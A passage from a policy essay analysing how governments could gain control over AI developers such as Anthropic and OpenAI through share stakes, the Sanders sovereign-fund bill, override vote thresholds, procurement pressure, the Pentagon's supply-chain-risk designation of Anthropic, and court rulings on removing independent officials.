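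The commission's directors would work towards five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could put these goals ahead of the company's financial interests and its duties as a public benefit corporation, and nobody could sue them for doing so. Public safety overlaps with the missions of Anthropic and OpenAI, but the bill does not rank the goals, so a director could vote to release a risky model because the company needed revenue to stay solvent, or vote against a safe one because it threatened jobs.

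#### Who would control the commission

Sanders designed the commission to be independent. The president would appoint its members with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies and would have to wait five years after leaving before working for one. Anthropic does not describe a waiting period for its trustees. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

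The bill's appointment rules could let a party that held the presidency and both chambers of Congress control the commission from its first day. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes candidates from a list of "bipartisan names". But the Senate majority leader would draw up the lists for four seats and the Speaker of the House those for the other three. Senior members of the minority party would have a right to be consulted on only five of the seven. One party could hold up to four seats, which is a majority.

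The bill does not stagger the commissioners' five-year terms either. If the first seven took office at about the same time, their successors would too, and a single election could decide who chose them all. Trustees who select their own successors, as at Anthropic, are far less exposed to elections, which lowers the risk of political capture but gives voters less say.

#### Separation and payouts

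Another part of the bill would require AI companies to separate from all other businesses within 90 days. An AI company could not share a director with any organisation that is not an AI company. Taken literally, this would stop Vas Narasimhan from sitting on Anthropic's board while he runs Novartis. It would also end the overlap between OpenAI's two boards, because the Foundation is a grant-making charity. The nine people who sit on both would have to leave one. Critics of the overlap would probably welcome that change.

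The bill also bars businesses outside AI from holding an AI company. If this covers minority stakes, Amazon might have to sell its Anthropic shares, and the sale would turn many non-voting shares into voting ones.

Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5% of its value each year, or more than $1,000 per American. The payments would total $350 billion a year, and unless the commission chose to sell shares, most of that would have to come from dividends that the companies' boards declared. A commission responsible for slowing dangerous development would therefore be under pressure to make the companies pay out more.

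Technology companies strongly oppose the bill. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, an analysis written for members of Congress, says that companies or their shareholders could challenge the bill's constitutionality in court. Their most obvious argument would be that the government was taking their property without compensation, and calling the transfer a tax may not be enough to defeat that argument.

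### The proposals compared

The two deals of 2025 and the two proposals of 2026 give a government very different kinds of power:

| | Share of the company | Votes | Board seats | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9% | Yes, but mostly promised to the board | None | None |
| US Steel | One golden share | None on ordinary matters | One | A list of major decisions |
| OpenAI's idea | 5% | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
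| Sanders bill | 50% of every class | All that the shares carry | As many as the shares can elect | Any that the shares carry |

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that any leading AI developer had agreed to give the US government shares. PYMNTS's *Congress Weighs Public Stake in AI’s Potential Wealth Boom*, published around the start of September, described Trump's plan as still under discussion. It also mentions a rival idea from Google for an industry body that would regulate AI companies and report to the US securities regulator, which would provide public oversight without public ownership.

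The Sanders bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it, and Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it. The 50% figure also has some support on the right. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, wants the companies to give up half their equity, though he would distribute it to citizens.

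### Arguments for and against public equity

In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026), Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, see public ownership mainly as a question of democracy. They ask whether the public will have any real say as a few AI companies change work and public debate. They point out that public bodies own all or part of companies such as Volkswagen and Renault, which has helped limit how many jobs moved abroad. They also see a financial case, since the US government's stake in Intel had grown to five times what it paid. But they criticise the Trump administration for making its deals with little or no public debate.

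Intel's share price is weak evidence for a general policy, because one successful investment cannot show how a portfolio would perform. The democratic argument is stronger, but it applies only if the public can influence how the government votes its shares. That argument fits the Sanders commission, with its published votes, better than a stake that a president negotiates in private.

DeHaven objects that a government with shares in AI companies cannot be a neutral regulator. It already buys from, taxes and investigates them, and it can sue or subsidise them. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, worries that officials would hesitate to enforce safety rules that reduced the value of the government's investment.

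This conflict becomes more serious as the stake grows. Suppose a delayed release cut an AI company's value by 10%. With 5% of OpenAI at its summer valuation, the government would lose about $4 billion on paper, which is small beside a federal budget of around $7 trillion. If the whole $7 trillion fund fell by 10%, it would lose $700 billion, and millions of voters might expect smaller payments. Alaska's payments from its oil fund fell from $3,284 per person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, so recipients would have reason to follow the companies' performance closely.

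Even a small stake could distort competition. If the government owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic, it would profit when OpenAI beat Anthropic to a contract or received faster approval for a model. Having every developer contribute, as Altman wishes, would reduce this problem, but the American Action Forum argues that government directors with the same goals in every boardroom could lead competing companies to act together. The Sanders bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this rule.

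It also warns that other directors might change their votes for fear of government retaliation, much as an override can make trustees cautious.

Much of this disagreement comes from treating shared gains and public influence as a single policy. If a state wants only money, it could take shares like Anthropic's Class N, though it would still have a financial reason to regulate gently. It can exert influence through regulation without owning anything, so the case for voting shares has to rest on decisions that regulation handles badly, such as whether to delay a model on the basis of evidence that only the company has. Anthropic and OpenAI created their trustee bodies for these same decisions.

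## What a state's votes could do under each charter

A state's power over an override depends on two numbers: q, the share of votes the override requires, and v, the share of the counted votes that the state holds. If everyone else together has less than q, the override fails without the state. Everyone else has 1 − v, so the state can block once v exceeds 1 − q. It can act alone once v reaches q. Until then it needs allies, and the fraction of the remaining votes it has to win is

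(q − v) / (1 − v)

For example, if a state has 10% of the votes and the threshold is 75%, it needs another 65 percentage points from the 90 that other holders have, or 72.2% of their votes.

| State's share of counted votes | Share of other votes needed at 75% | Blocks at 75%? | Share of other votes needed at 85% | Blocks at 85%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.2% | No | 83.3% | No |
| 20% | 68.8% | No | 81.3% | Yes |
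| 30% | 64.3% | Yes | 78.6% | Yes |
| 50% | 50% | Yes | 70% | Yes |

The 75% and 85% thresholds are illustrative. Anthropic used 75% for its combined vote until November 2025. Ending the Trust now reportedly requires 85%, though it is unclear which shares count.

As a state's stake grows, its need for allies to pass an override falls only slowly. But it gains the power to block an override abruptly, and at a much smaller stake than it would need to pass one alone. If an override requires 85% of the votes, a state that increases its share from 14% to 16% becomes able to block one that everyone else supports.

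Turnout can matter as much as the threshold. Low turnout among small investors protects the trustees if the rule counts all outstanding votes, but helps the largest holder if it counts only votes cast. Suppose a state has 30% of the votes, the threshold is 75%, and only 60% of the other votes are cast. If the rule counts all outstanding votes, the state loses even if everyone who votes supports it, because their votes total only 72%. If the rule counts only votes cast, the state needs about 57% of the other votes cast.

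### A state with 40% of Anthropic's Class A shares

Class A shares together carry 49.9% of Anthropic's general vote, so a state with 40% of them has about 20% of that vote. The founders could use their share to outvote the state on each of the three board seats that stockholders fill, even if every other Class A holder sided with the state.

The state's position improves if the founders cannot form a majority among themselves, because their share of the vote is then divided in proportion to the votes Class A holders cast. If all Class A holders vote, the state's 40% of Class A counts as 40% of the whole, and it needs just over a sixth of the other Class A votes to win a seat. If fewer than two-thirds of the other Class A votes are cast, the state already has a majority of the Class A votes cast and needs no other holder's support.

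The same arithmetic applies once the founders' share ends, though staggered elections would then slow the state down.

| | Founders vote together | Founders' share follows Class A | Founders' share has ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| State's general vote | About 20% | 40% | 40% |
| The three stockholder seats | Founders decide | State needs just over a sixth of other Class A votes | The same, over several annual elections |
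| The Trust's four seats | No vote | No vote | No vote |

The bottom row doesn't change because only the Class T share votes on the Trust's directors. After the founders' share ended, a state with enough allies might remove one of those directors for cause, but the Trust would presumably name the replacement.

The state also cannot buy a role in the procedure for the designated seat, in which employees may settle a dispute between the Trust and the board's nominating committee. Employees get their voting shares through their jobs. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employees lose these shares if they go to work for a rival.

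To gain anything over the Trust's seats, a state has to use the override. What 40% of Class A is worth there depends on which votes count towards the 85%:

| How the vote works | State's share of counted votes | What it needs to end the Trust | Can it block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founders' share counts | About 20% | The founders and half of the other Class A votes | Yes |
| Only Class A counts | 40% | 75% of the other Class A votes | Yes |
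| No vote until the founders' share ends | None now, 40% later | 75% of the other Class A votes, later | Only later |

If the founders' share counts, a state needs just over 30% of Class A to block, which equals just over 15% of the general vote. If only Class A counts, it needs just over 15% of the class. At a company valuation of $1 trillion, the 15% stake would cost less than $150 billion, since Class A is only part of the company.

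*Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the trust agreement Anthropic filed with its listing documents excludes the founders' share when determining which stockholders may sue to enforce the Trust. This may mean that only Class A counts toward the 85% vote, but the agreement could define the pool of shares differently for that vote.

Sharma also gives the threshold for those lawsuits, a term Anthropic had kept private since 2023. A stockholder or group needs 10% of the counted shares, must have held them continuously for a year, and must keep them until the case ends. A state could therefore sue the trustees with a smaller stake than it would need to block an override. The one-year holding requirement would discourage a raider seeking a quick profit, but a government can easily wait that long.

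A large state holding also makes it harder for other investors to sue. They need 10% of all shares to bring a case, so if the state has 40%, investors who suspect that it has captured the trustees need the holders of a sixth of the remaining shares to join. The company, the voting trustees and the founders' company can each sue without meeting this threshold. If the state had captured the company and most of the trustees, outside investors without 10% would depend on the founders or a dissenting trustee to sue.

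#### When ending the Trust would help the state

A state might want to keep the Trust for some years and then end it. If it ended the Trust while the founders' share was in force, the Trust's four seats would probably go to the founders. If it waited until that share was no longer in force, the seats would pass to Class A holders, and a state with 40% would be by far the largest of them.

Ending the Trust would also remove a check unrelated to board seats. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models, normally leaves the final judgment on risk to the chief executive and a responsible officer. But the company sometimes justifies going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the risks that other developers already create. When it relies heavily on that argument, Sharma explains, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. This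 gives the Trust a narrow veto, which rests on company policy instead of the charter. A state in a hurry to match a foreign rival would find the argument about other developers especially useful, so it would have a particular reason to want the Trust's approval requirement removed.

With a 40% stake, the state could not remove this check by itself. It would also need three-quarters of all other Class A votes, which would be difficult to win even for a popular proposal because many small investors never vote. A stake of this size is much more useful for blocking a proposal than for ending the Trust.

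### A state with non-voting shares

A government that owned 40% of the whole company through Anthropic's Class N shares would have almost none of this power. It would probably have no part in the override either, since the old version of the override excluded investors' non-voting stock. If it held more than half of the class, it could block amendments that harmed its own shares, but it could not change the board's membership.

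A state that wanted to hold Class N shares would normally have to get them from the company. If it bought them from Amazon or Google, they would generally convert to Class A, which would give the state votes even if it didn't want them.

Rijo reports that Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%. If Class A made up 70% of all Anthropic's economic shares and Amazon sold a full 12% to a state, Class A would grow to 82% of the company and the state would own 14.6% of the class. That is just short of what the state would need to block a decision requiring 85% approval, and it could buy the remaining shares it needed on the exchange.

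Conversion could also help a state that began without votes. If the state held 40% of the company as Class N shares and the other 60% were Class A, it could sell half its holding to a friendly investment fund. Those shares would become Class A and give the fund 25% of the class, enough to block a vote that requires 85% of Class A. Whether this would work depends on how strictly the charter defines "unaffiliated". A fund that the state owned would presumably not qualify, but a private fund whose managers hoped for more state business might.

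### A state with 5% or 50% of OpenAI

At OpenAI, the state's main problem is that stockholders have no known override. They can remove up to a third of the board in a year by a two-thirds vote, but the Foundation appoints the replacements.

The 5% stake that OpenAI has discussed with the US government would barely affect how hard it is to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes, even if the shares carried ordinary votes. If the two-thirds rule counts all outstanding shares and the Foundation has about 23%, the other stockholders now need roughly 87% of their combined votes to do so. If the government voted with them, they would need 84% if its shares were newly issued, or 80% if the shares came from the Foundation's holding.

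A government with a small stake that voted with the Foundation would strengthen whoever controls the Foundation, because its directors would be harder to remove. If the government's shares were newly issued, the two would together hold about 27% and would need only another 6.5 points, instead of more than 10, to block a two-thirds vote.

With 50% of the ordinary votes, a state could prevent anyone else from removing directors. If it reached 50% through newly issued shares, the Foundation's stake would fall to 11.5%, and the state would need about 43% of the remaining stockholders' votes to remove a director itself.

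The state would have more power over charter amendments. Delaware's general rule requires a majority of all outstanding votes, so a state with half of them could block an amendment. It still could not take away the Foundation's rights, but it could stop the Foundation or either board from improving the charter, for example by adding a stronger right for the safety committee.

Under Senator Sanders's bill, the government and the Foundation would hold equal amounts of Class N stock, so each could probably block the other's choice of directors. Directors of a Delaware company normally stay in office until their successors are elected, so a deadlock would at first keep the nine sitting directors in office.

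That protection would weaken if the government found enough allies to dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote. Their seats could then stay empty until the Foundation accepted someone the government wanted. The government could offer to approve one of the Foundation's candidates for each of its own that the Foundation approved, which would give it close to half the board after enough vacancies.

The bill would give the government exactly half of the general vote at Anthropic. Under Anthropic's filing, the founders' share class has 50.1% of that vote, so half of the class would carry 25.05%. Half of Class A would add the other 24.95%. With half of Class T as well, the government could block the election of any new director, whether the seat belonged to the Trust or to stockholders, but it could not elect one by itself.

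### How one large holder changes the override

The failsafe that Morley and colleagues describe suits a company with many investors. Those investors disagree about a lot, so if 85% of them want to remove the trustees, the trustees have probably done something seriously wrong.

That evidence is weaker when one party holds many of the votes. If 100 investors have one vote each and the threshold is 85%, 85 investors must agree to end the trustees' powers. If one investor instead holds 50 votes and 50 others hold one each, only 36 investors must agree, but the large investor must be one of them. With a 75% threshold, the number falls from 75 investors to 26.

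Ordinary investors mostly want the company to be worth more, which gives the trustees some idea of what would provoke a vote. A government with a large holding may instead act on military or political grounds. Other investors might join it for their own reasons, such as believing that the trustees had cost them money, and together they could reach the threshold without agreeing on what the trustees had done wrong.

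Fried's argument that the threat of dismissal keeps trustees from pushing conflicts too far is less reassuring in these circumstances. If the trustees know that one holder could assemble the majority, or that no majority can form without it, they will pay most attention to that holder. The override would then give the state influence even in years when no one calls a vote.

Raising the threshold, which seems the natural remedy, also protects whoever the trustees are at the time. If a state had quietly gained influence over three of the five trustees, other investors would need 85% of the votes to end or change the arrangement, and the state could block them with 16%.

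No single threshold can both deny a large shareholder a veto and make it hard for that shareholder to end the trustees' powers. A holder of 40% of the votes has a veto if the threshold is above 60%. At 60%, it needs only a third of the other votes to end the trustees' powers. Raising the threshold to 85% means it needs three-quarters of them, but also gives it a veto. A state with more than half the counted votes has a veto at every threshold above 50%. A board can keep both risks low only for smaller holdings, and otherwise has to choose which to reduce. With 10% of the votes and a threshold of 85%, a state cannot block a vote alone and needs five-sixths of the other votes to act.

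A state that valued the trustees' independence could use its veto to save the Trust if private investors tried to abolish it for delaying a dangerous product. A state might do this because governments answer for public safety in a way that investment funds do not. But the state would have the same votes after a change of government, and could also use them to defend trustees who had become its allies. Nobody could tell from the vote alone whether the state was protecting the trustees' independence or its own interests.

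### Whether founders and other investors would refuse

An obvious reply is that a state with 40% or even 60% of Class A would never find the allies it needed. Anthropic's founders have spent years building the structure, and the company's filing calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). They also don't need a state's money at the moment. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed, although it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing.

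If the founders' share counts towards the 85% and they vote it together, no state could end the Trust without them. This is the Trust's best protection against an outside majority, but it does not affect the state's veto, because a state can withhold its votes on its own.

The protection also depends on very few people. Four of the seven founders decide how to vote the share, but a state may not need to win over four. If fewer than four vote against the state, the founders have no majority for opposing it, and their share presumably follows the Class A split. Four abstentions would produce this result, and they are much easier to ask for than votes of support. A founder who would never vote for a ministry's candidate might still abstain to avoid a public fight with the government, or because of a conflict of interest.

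Some founders could have a reason to cooperate with a large state holder if ending the Trust would let them choose the whole board. The state could supply Class A votes in return for a promised board seat or an understanding about military work. A state with 40% of Class A would still need about half of the other Class A votes to reach the required majority, or fewer from other holders if the founders added their own ordinary shares. The founders owned about 10% of the company before the listing, all of it in Class A. If they still held 10% of that class, they and a state with 60% could end the Trust without any other holder's votes.

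No founder has shown any sign of wanting such a bargain, and it would damage the reputation for safety that much of Anthropic's business depends on. But the structure doesn't rule it out, and the founders who would have to refuse it are the people the Trust limits most.

If only Class A counts, the founders' special share no longer protects the Trust, and their ordinary shares matter more. Assuming that Class N made up 30% of the company, their 10% of the company would be about 14% of Class A, close to the 15% needed to block. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with less than 3% of the class, though they might keep control of some of the donated votes. According to Rijo, two charities that own Anthropic stock have given Dario Amodei, the chief executive, irrevocable authority to vote their shares. If other recipients did the same, the founders as a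 group would keep the votes attached to the donated shares, but those votes would be concentrated in Amodei, who deals with the government on the company's behalf.

A state could try to end the founders' voting control by buying them out. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes a plan under which founder control lasts only while at least three of the seven keep a minimum number of shares. Five founders would therefore have to sell. Each owned about 240 million shares and can apparently sell 98% of them before losing a place in the group, so the state would have to buy slightly more than 1.18 billion shares, or 7% of the company. At a valuation of $1 trillion, that would cost about $70 billion, and the founders' majority would end 90 days later. The buyout would fail if the founders kept the last 2%, so it would work only with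 founders who already wanted to leave.

Other investors are less dependable than the founders. A pension fund may vote against the state at every meeting and still sell its shares to the state at a good price, which its managers may be legally required to accept. Each sale transfers votes from a possible opponent to the state. If the state went from 40% to 70% of Class A this way, it would need half of the other Class A votes to end the Trust, instead of three-quarters.

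At OpenAI, a refusal by other stockholders would make little difference, because they have no power over appointments. A state seeking that power would need the consent of the Foundation and of the two attorneys general who made the Foundation's control a condition of the 2025 restructuring. Fortune quotes a prediction that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to modify that agreement if the company's structure makes it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. If they agreed to let ordinary stockholders elect the board by majority vote, a state with 50% of the votes would need one more share to choose every director.

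## How a government can gain control without winning a vote

A state that loses every shareholder vote still has powers that other shareholders lack. It makes the laws that charters depend on, buys what companies sell, grants licences, prosecutes people and can sometimes refuse to be sued. A trustee body influences a company by choosing its directors, but most of these powers work regardless of who the directors are.

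### What each power bypasses

Legislation is the most far-reaching method, because it can change the law the charter depends on. Delaware's corporation code reserves the legislature's right to amend it, and amendments apply to existing companies. The legislature could rewrite the law on share classes or purpose trusts without the consent of Anthropic's stockholders or trustees.

In 1816 New Hampshire tried to take control of Dartmouth, a private college, by enlarging its self-selecting board and letting the governor and his council fill the new seats. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1819 that the college's charter was a contract, which the Constitution forbids states to impair. States responded by reserving the right to amend charters they granted later, as Delaware does.

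The Contract Clause of the Constitution, which saved Dartmouth's trustees, restricts the states but not Congress. A federal law that moved the Trust's powers to a ministry would face other limits, mainly the rule that the government must pay for property it takes. But the Trust's single share has no claim on profits, which keeps the trustees disinterested, and no market price, so the government might owe very little for taking it.

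A government can use its purchasing to put pressure on a company without changing the trustees' rights. Suppose a ministry offers a large contract on condition that the company drops a safety rule. The trustees can still elect whomever they like, but the directors they elect now have to weigh the revenue lost by refusing against the company's mission.

A government can use licences to get around the trustees' right to advance notice. AI developers need officials' permission for some exports, for classified work and for much of what it takes to build and power a data centre. An official can attach a condition to that permission in a phone call to the chief executive, so the company has no formal decision to report to its trustees.

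An emergency order can take a decision away from the board. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can require a company to accept government orders and fill them ahead of others. Wilful refusal is a crime, and a company that obeys has a defence against claims for damages. It is unclear whether the act lets a president demand an AI model on terms its developer has never offered anyone.

A government can use prosecutors and investigators to pressure individual trustees. Anthropic's trustees own no stock, but they could still be subpoenaed and have to pay for lawyers. The government would not need a conviction, because an investigation could easily outlast a trustee's one-year term, and the other trustees might hesitate to renew someone under suspicion.

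Government immunity weakens the lawsuits that trustee designs rely on for enforcement. People can sue the US government only where Congress has consented. Congress has consented to suits that ask a judge to stop unlawful agency action, but much less often to suits seeking compensation for it. A private investor who controlled a Delaware company would owe duties to its other stockholders, who could sue to enforce them. A federal agency with the same shares might claim immunity. Foreign governments have less protection, because US law generally lets people sue them over commercial activity, which would probably include voting their shares.

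### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US government had no known stake in Anthropic when it used several of these powers against the company in February 2026. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses".

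According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It did not think Claude could carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and it believed that existing law had not caught up with AI surveillance. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and it could not change or shut down a model it had already delivered.

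On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Dario Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the department would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from federal agencies and defence partners, or it might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The department would thus be treating Anthropic as either a danger to national security or an essential supplier.

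Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Some agencies began cutting off Claude that day. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the measures, and the company estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

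Only three days passed between the ultimatum and the ban, probably too few for trustees to change the company's answer by electing new directors.

#### Two laws and two courts

Two laws let the Department of War designate a supplier a supply chain risk and exclude it from sensitive computer systems. Congress passed the older one in 2010 because it feared adversaries would sabotage or subvert military technology. The department used both against Anthropic, which therefore had to sue in two courts, as Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains.

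| | Law of 2010 (Section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
| Early ruling | Blocked the measures on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from the memo's main argument, that Anthropic might tamper with Claude through a back door. The day after the formal designation, the memo's author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, had emailed Anthropic that the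 two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Lin's ruling left the department free to buy its AI elsewhere. OpenAI had announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. A developer that wins in court can therefore still lose the government's business to a competitor, and courts can do little about that form of pressure.

The appeals court in Washington deferred far more to the department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In April, the court had weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

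In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the department's case that a supplier reserving control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about operations. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it does not explain why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude in its own accounts department, as Hegseth's announcement implied. CCIA, a technology industry association, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

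The government has since described a narrower ban. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that its lawyers told the court in San Francisco, among other things, that defence contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the department. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the designation upheld in Washington likewise covers the military's own use and contractors' work for the Pentagon.

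On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The designation under the 2018 law stands in the meantime.

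Anthropic raised a record sum on the stock exchange in November despite the designation. Most of its customers are not defence contractors, and Lin's orders had blocked the broadest measures since March. A developer that depended on government contracts, or that sued in a less sympathetic court, might have given in before any judge ruled.

#### The Trust's part in the dispute

The Trust played no visible part in the refusal. The court's account of the negotiations names Amodei, who announced the refusal, and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, but no trustee. Trustees may have advised in private, and the directors they had elected may have backed Amodei. But nothing in the public record shows that the company would have answered differently without the Trust.

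The dispute would have tested the Trust only if Amodei had accepted the department's terms. The trustees would then have had to decide whether dropping the two restrictions betrayed Anthropic's mission, and whether to replace directors over it. But they might not have learned of the change in time, because rewriting one customer's terms of use may not require advance notice to the Trust.

A stronger trustee body might also have made the conflict worse. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and Michael's memo listed the company's alleged demand for an approval role as one reason its risk had increased. The government based that charge on an offer to consider exceptions to the two restrictions in real time. If the charter had given trustees a formal veto over military uses, officials would have had a much better argument that someone outside the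 chain of command could interrupt a mission.

The department's position can also be defended on democratic grounds, because voters elect the president but not Anthropic's trustees or executives. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions, and claimed only a right not to supply a product for uses the company considered unsafe. That distinction works as long as the government can buy from someone else. It becomes harder to maintain if one developer is far ahead of the rest, or if the government owns much of the company refusing.

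A large stake might also have changed the government's incentives. If it had owned 40% of Anthropic's Class A shares, telling contractors to drop Claude would have hurt its own investment. But it could also have applied pressure in less damaging ways, such as threatening to sell the shares or sue the trustees.

### Two boards taken over in 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration tried to take control of two nonprofit corporations that Congress had set up with their own boards. The outcome of both disputes depended on who had the power to dismiss directors.

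The Corporation for Public Broadcasting distributed federal money to local radio and television stations. It is not a government agency under the 1967 law that created it, although the president appoints its directors with the Senate's consent. On 28 April 2025 the White House told three of the five directors that Trump had dismissed them. The corporation sued, arguing that no law allowed a president to remove directors of a private corporation. The government replied that the power to appoint includes the power to dismiss.

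In June Judge Randolph Moss denied the corporation an injunction. But its board had already changed the bylaws so that removing a director required a two-thirds vote of the other directors, and the three stayed on the board. The Justice Department sued them in July to force them out.

The supermajority rule had helped the directors keep their seats, but the same month Congress made the dispute over those seats largely irrelevant by cancelling the corporation's federal funding for the next two years, about $1.1 billion. The corporation began closing in August, and in January 2026 its directors voted to dissolve it.

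The US Institute of Peace, which Congress founded in 1984 to study and help resolve conflicts, had stronger legal protection. The US president could dismiss an appointed director only for reasons such as a serious crime or neglect of duty, or if eight directors or certain congressional committees recommended it. In March 2025 the White House dismissed the appointed directors without following these procedures. The three remaining members, who included the secretaries of state and defence, sat on the board because of their government jobs. They replaced the institute's president, and the new management entered the building with help from the police.

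Judge Beryl Howell ruled in May that the takeover was unlawful. She held that the institute did not exercise the president's executive power, so the limits on dismissal applied. In June an appeals panel suspended her ruling because it thought the institute probably did exercise that power through its work abroad, and the administration regained control. The administration had already dismissed most of the staff, so even if the old board had finally won, it would have recovered an almost empty organisation.

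Three officials in reserved seats remained on the board after the dismissals, so the government could act in the board's name at once instead of waiting for the Senate to confirm new directors. A trustee body that reserves a few seats for ministers, perhaps to keep the state informed, runs the same risk if anyone can suddenly remove the other members.

Neither case shows that a president could dismiss Anthropic's trustees. Congress created both corporations, presidents appointed most or all of their directors, and both depended on federal money. No president has appointed any of Anthropic's trustees, so a president could not derive a power to dismiss them from a power to appoint them. The two corporations more closely resemble a publicly owned developer that a government founds and funds.

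### What the Supreme Court changed

On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court greatly weakened the legal position of independent officials. It upheld, by six votes to three, Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) explains that the law had allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". Trump had cited none of these grounds, saying only that Slaughter's service did not fit the administration's priorities.

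The court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect such officials from being fired. The ruling could affect about two dozen agencies led by boards or commissions, according to Schonfeld (2026) in *Supreme Court strengthens Trump’s firing power at independent agencies*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that it left the president with "far greater power than ever before".

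Eleven days before the ruling, Senator Sanders had introduced a bill to create a fund of AI shares. It used the same wording to protect the seven commissioners who would vote those shares. If the ruling applies to the commission, as seems likely, that protection would have no effect. A new president could dismiss all seven commissioners on the first day in office and nominate replacements, who would then vote half the shares of every large AI developer.

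*Supreme Court backs Trump purge of regulatory agencies* (World Socialist Web Site, 2026), which is hostile to the decision, reports that members of the Federal Reserve's board keep their protection from removal. A public AI body modeled on the central bank might not get the same protection. In an earlier order, from May 2025, the court called the Federal Reserve a uniquely structured, quasi-private body and linked it to the country's first national banks, a history that a new AI commission would not have.

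#### When a company is part of the government

The president's power to dismiss officials extends to a company only if the company counts as part of the government, and government ownership of shares does not settle that. In a 1995 case about the passenger railway Amtrak, the Supreme Court held that a corporation is part of the government, at least where constitutional rights are concerned, if the government created it by a special law to pursue public goals and keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. Amtrak met this test even though Congress had stated in the law creating it that it was not a government agency. In 2015 the court again treated Amtrak as part of the government, this time in a dispute over the separation of powers.

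Temporary control does not necessarily make a company part of the government. A federal agency took charge of the mortgage company Fannie Mae in 2008, but an appeals court ruled in 2017 that Fannie Mae had not become part of the government, because the arrangement was not meant to be permanent.

By this standard, Anthropic would stay private even if a state bought 40% or 60% of its Class A shares, because no special law created it and the state could not appoint most of its board. The companies in Sanders's bill would probably stay private too, although the commission that voted their shares would be a government body. A national AI developer created by statute, with a board appointed by the president, would almost certainly count as part of the government.

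If the developer were legally part of the government and its trustees' work counted as executive power, the president could probably dismiss them at will, even if the statute or charter gave them fixed terms. A statute that made trustees public officials could therefore leave them easier to remove than a private agreement would. The developer would also probably be unable to use the argument that won Anthropic its case in San Francisco, because the First Amendment protects private speakers from the government and generally gives one part of the government no rights against another. In return, the public would gain a developer that had to respect users' constitutional rights.

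### Hungary's university foundations

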